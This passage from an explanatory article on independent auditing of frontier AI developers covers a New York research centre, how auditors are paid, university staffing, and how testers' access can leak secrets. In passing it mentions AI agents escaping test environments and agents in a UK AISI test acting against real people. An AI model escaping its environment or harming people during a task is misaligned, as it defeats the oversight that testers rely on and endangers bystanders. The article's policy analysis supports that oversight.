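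About 80 researchers from across the state will test AI systems for safety and security. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* reports that Morrisett wants to adapt formal methods, which use mathematics to prove how software will behave, to stop agents from escaping their test environments, which is close to what went wrong at OpenAI. But the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. The state's RAISE Act will require more disclosure from January 2027, but it won't open up unreleased models. The centre could therefore repeat a company's tests on a released model, but it couldn't have investigated the Hugging Face attack without an invitation from OpenAI.

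### Can auditors be independent of companies they rely on?

An auditor who needs a company's permission to work has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Refusing payment, as METR does, removes the financial dependence but not the need for access. If companies do pay, the small number of frontier developers makes an auditor more dependent on each one. In other industries, people start to question an auditor's independence when a single client provides more than about 10% or 15% of its fees. An audit firm whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equal amounts would get 20% of its fees from each.

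Brundage and colleagues reply that auditors could also serve other AI companies, and that their payment should never depend on the result. But they accept that an auditor might still soften a report in the hope of future work, so they wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards paying auditors in ways that don't make them depend on the companies they audit. One possibility is for every developer to pay into a common fund from which an oversight body hires the auditors. This would address the financial dependence, but auditors would also need access. A legal right to inspect would help far more than goodwill, because a company couldn't punish a critical auditor by keeping her out the next time.

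### Do universities have the staff and security?

Few university departments could audit a frontier developer on their own. They would need experts in hacking, biology, machine learning and company governance who are available at short notice when a model is nearly ready. They would also have to protect secrets that foreign intelligence services want, in buildings open to students. Even a specialised government institute can have trouble, as UK AISI found when agents in one of its tests took action against real people.

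Universities don't have to do the whole audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could take responsibility for it and bring in specialists for particular parts. A virologist, for example, could judge a model's answers to biology questions without learning how the company trained it. The New York centre shows that a state can also bring together scientists from several universities and give them substantial computing power through Empire AI, a $500 million public-private partnership. Such a centre probably won't be able to handle unreleased models safely for some time, but it can already test released ones and develop better methods for others to use.

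### Could access leak secrets?

Companies have good reason to worry about leaks. A tester with deep access might learn how to bypass a safety filter, and could sell that knowledge or pass it on by accident. An auditor who works for several developers might unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. The risk rises with the level of access, so companies have the most reason to refuse the tests that reveal the most about a model.

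Other industries manage similar risks. When one company considers buying another, a separate team often examines the confidential records and keeps them from colleagues who could exploit them. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts, records of everything a tester opens, and access through software that keeps the model on the company's own servers. The most sensitive work could take place at the company's offices, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation. These methods should be enough for AL2 but are less reassuring for AL3, where a leak could help someone copy the model.

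Secure computing may eventually reduce that risk too. Anthropic and UK AISI have tested a system that lets outsiders run evaluations while the company keeps its model private and the evaluators keep their questions private. By January 2026 it had worked only on small models that weren't in commercial use.
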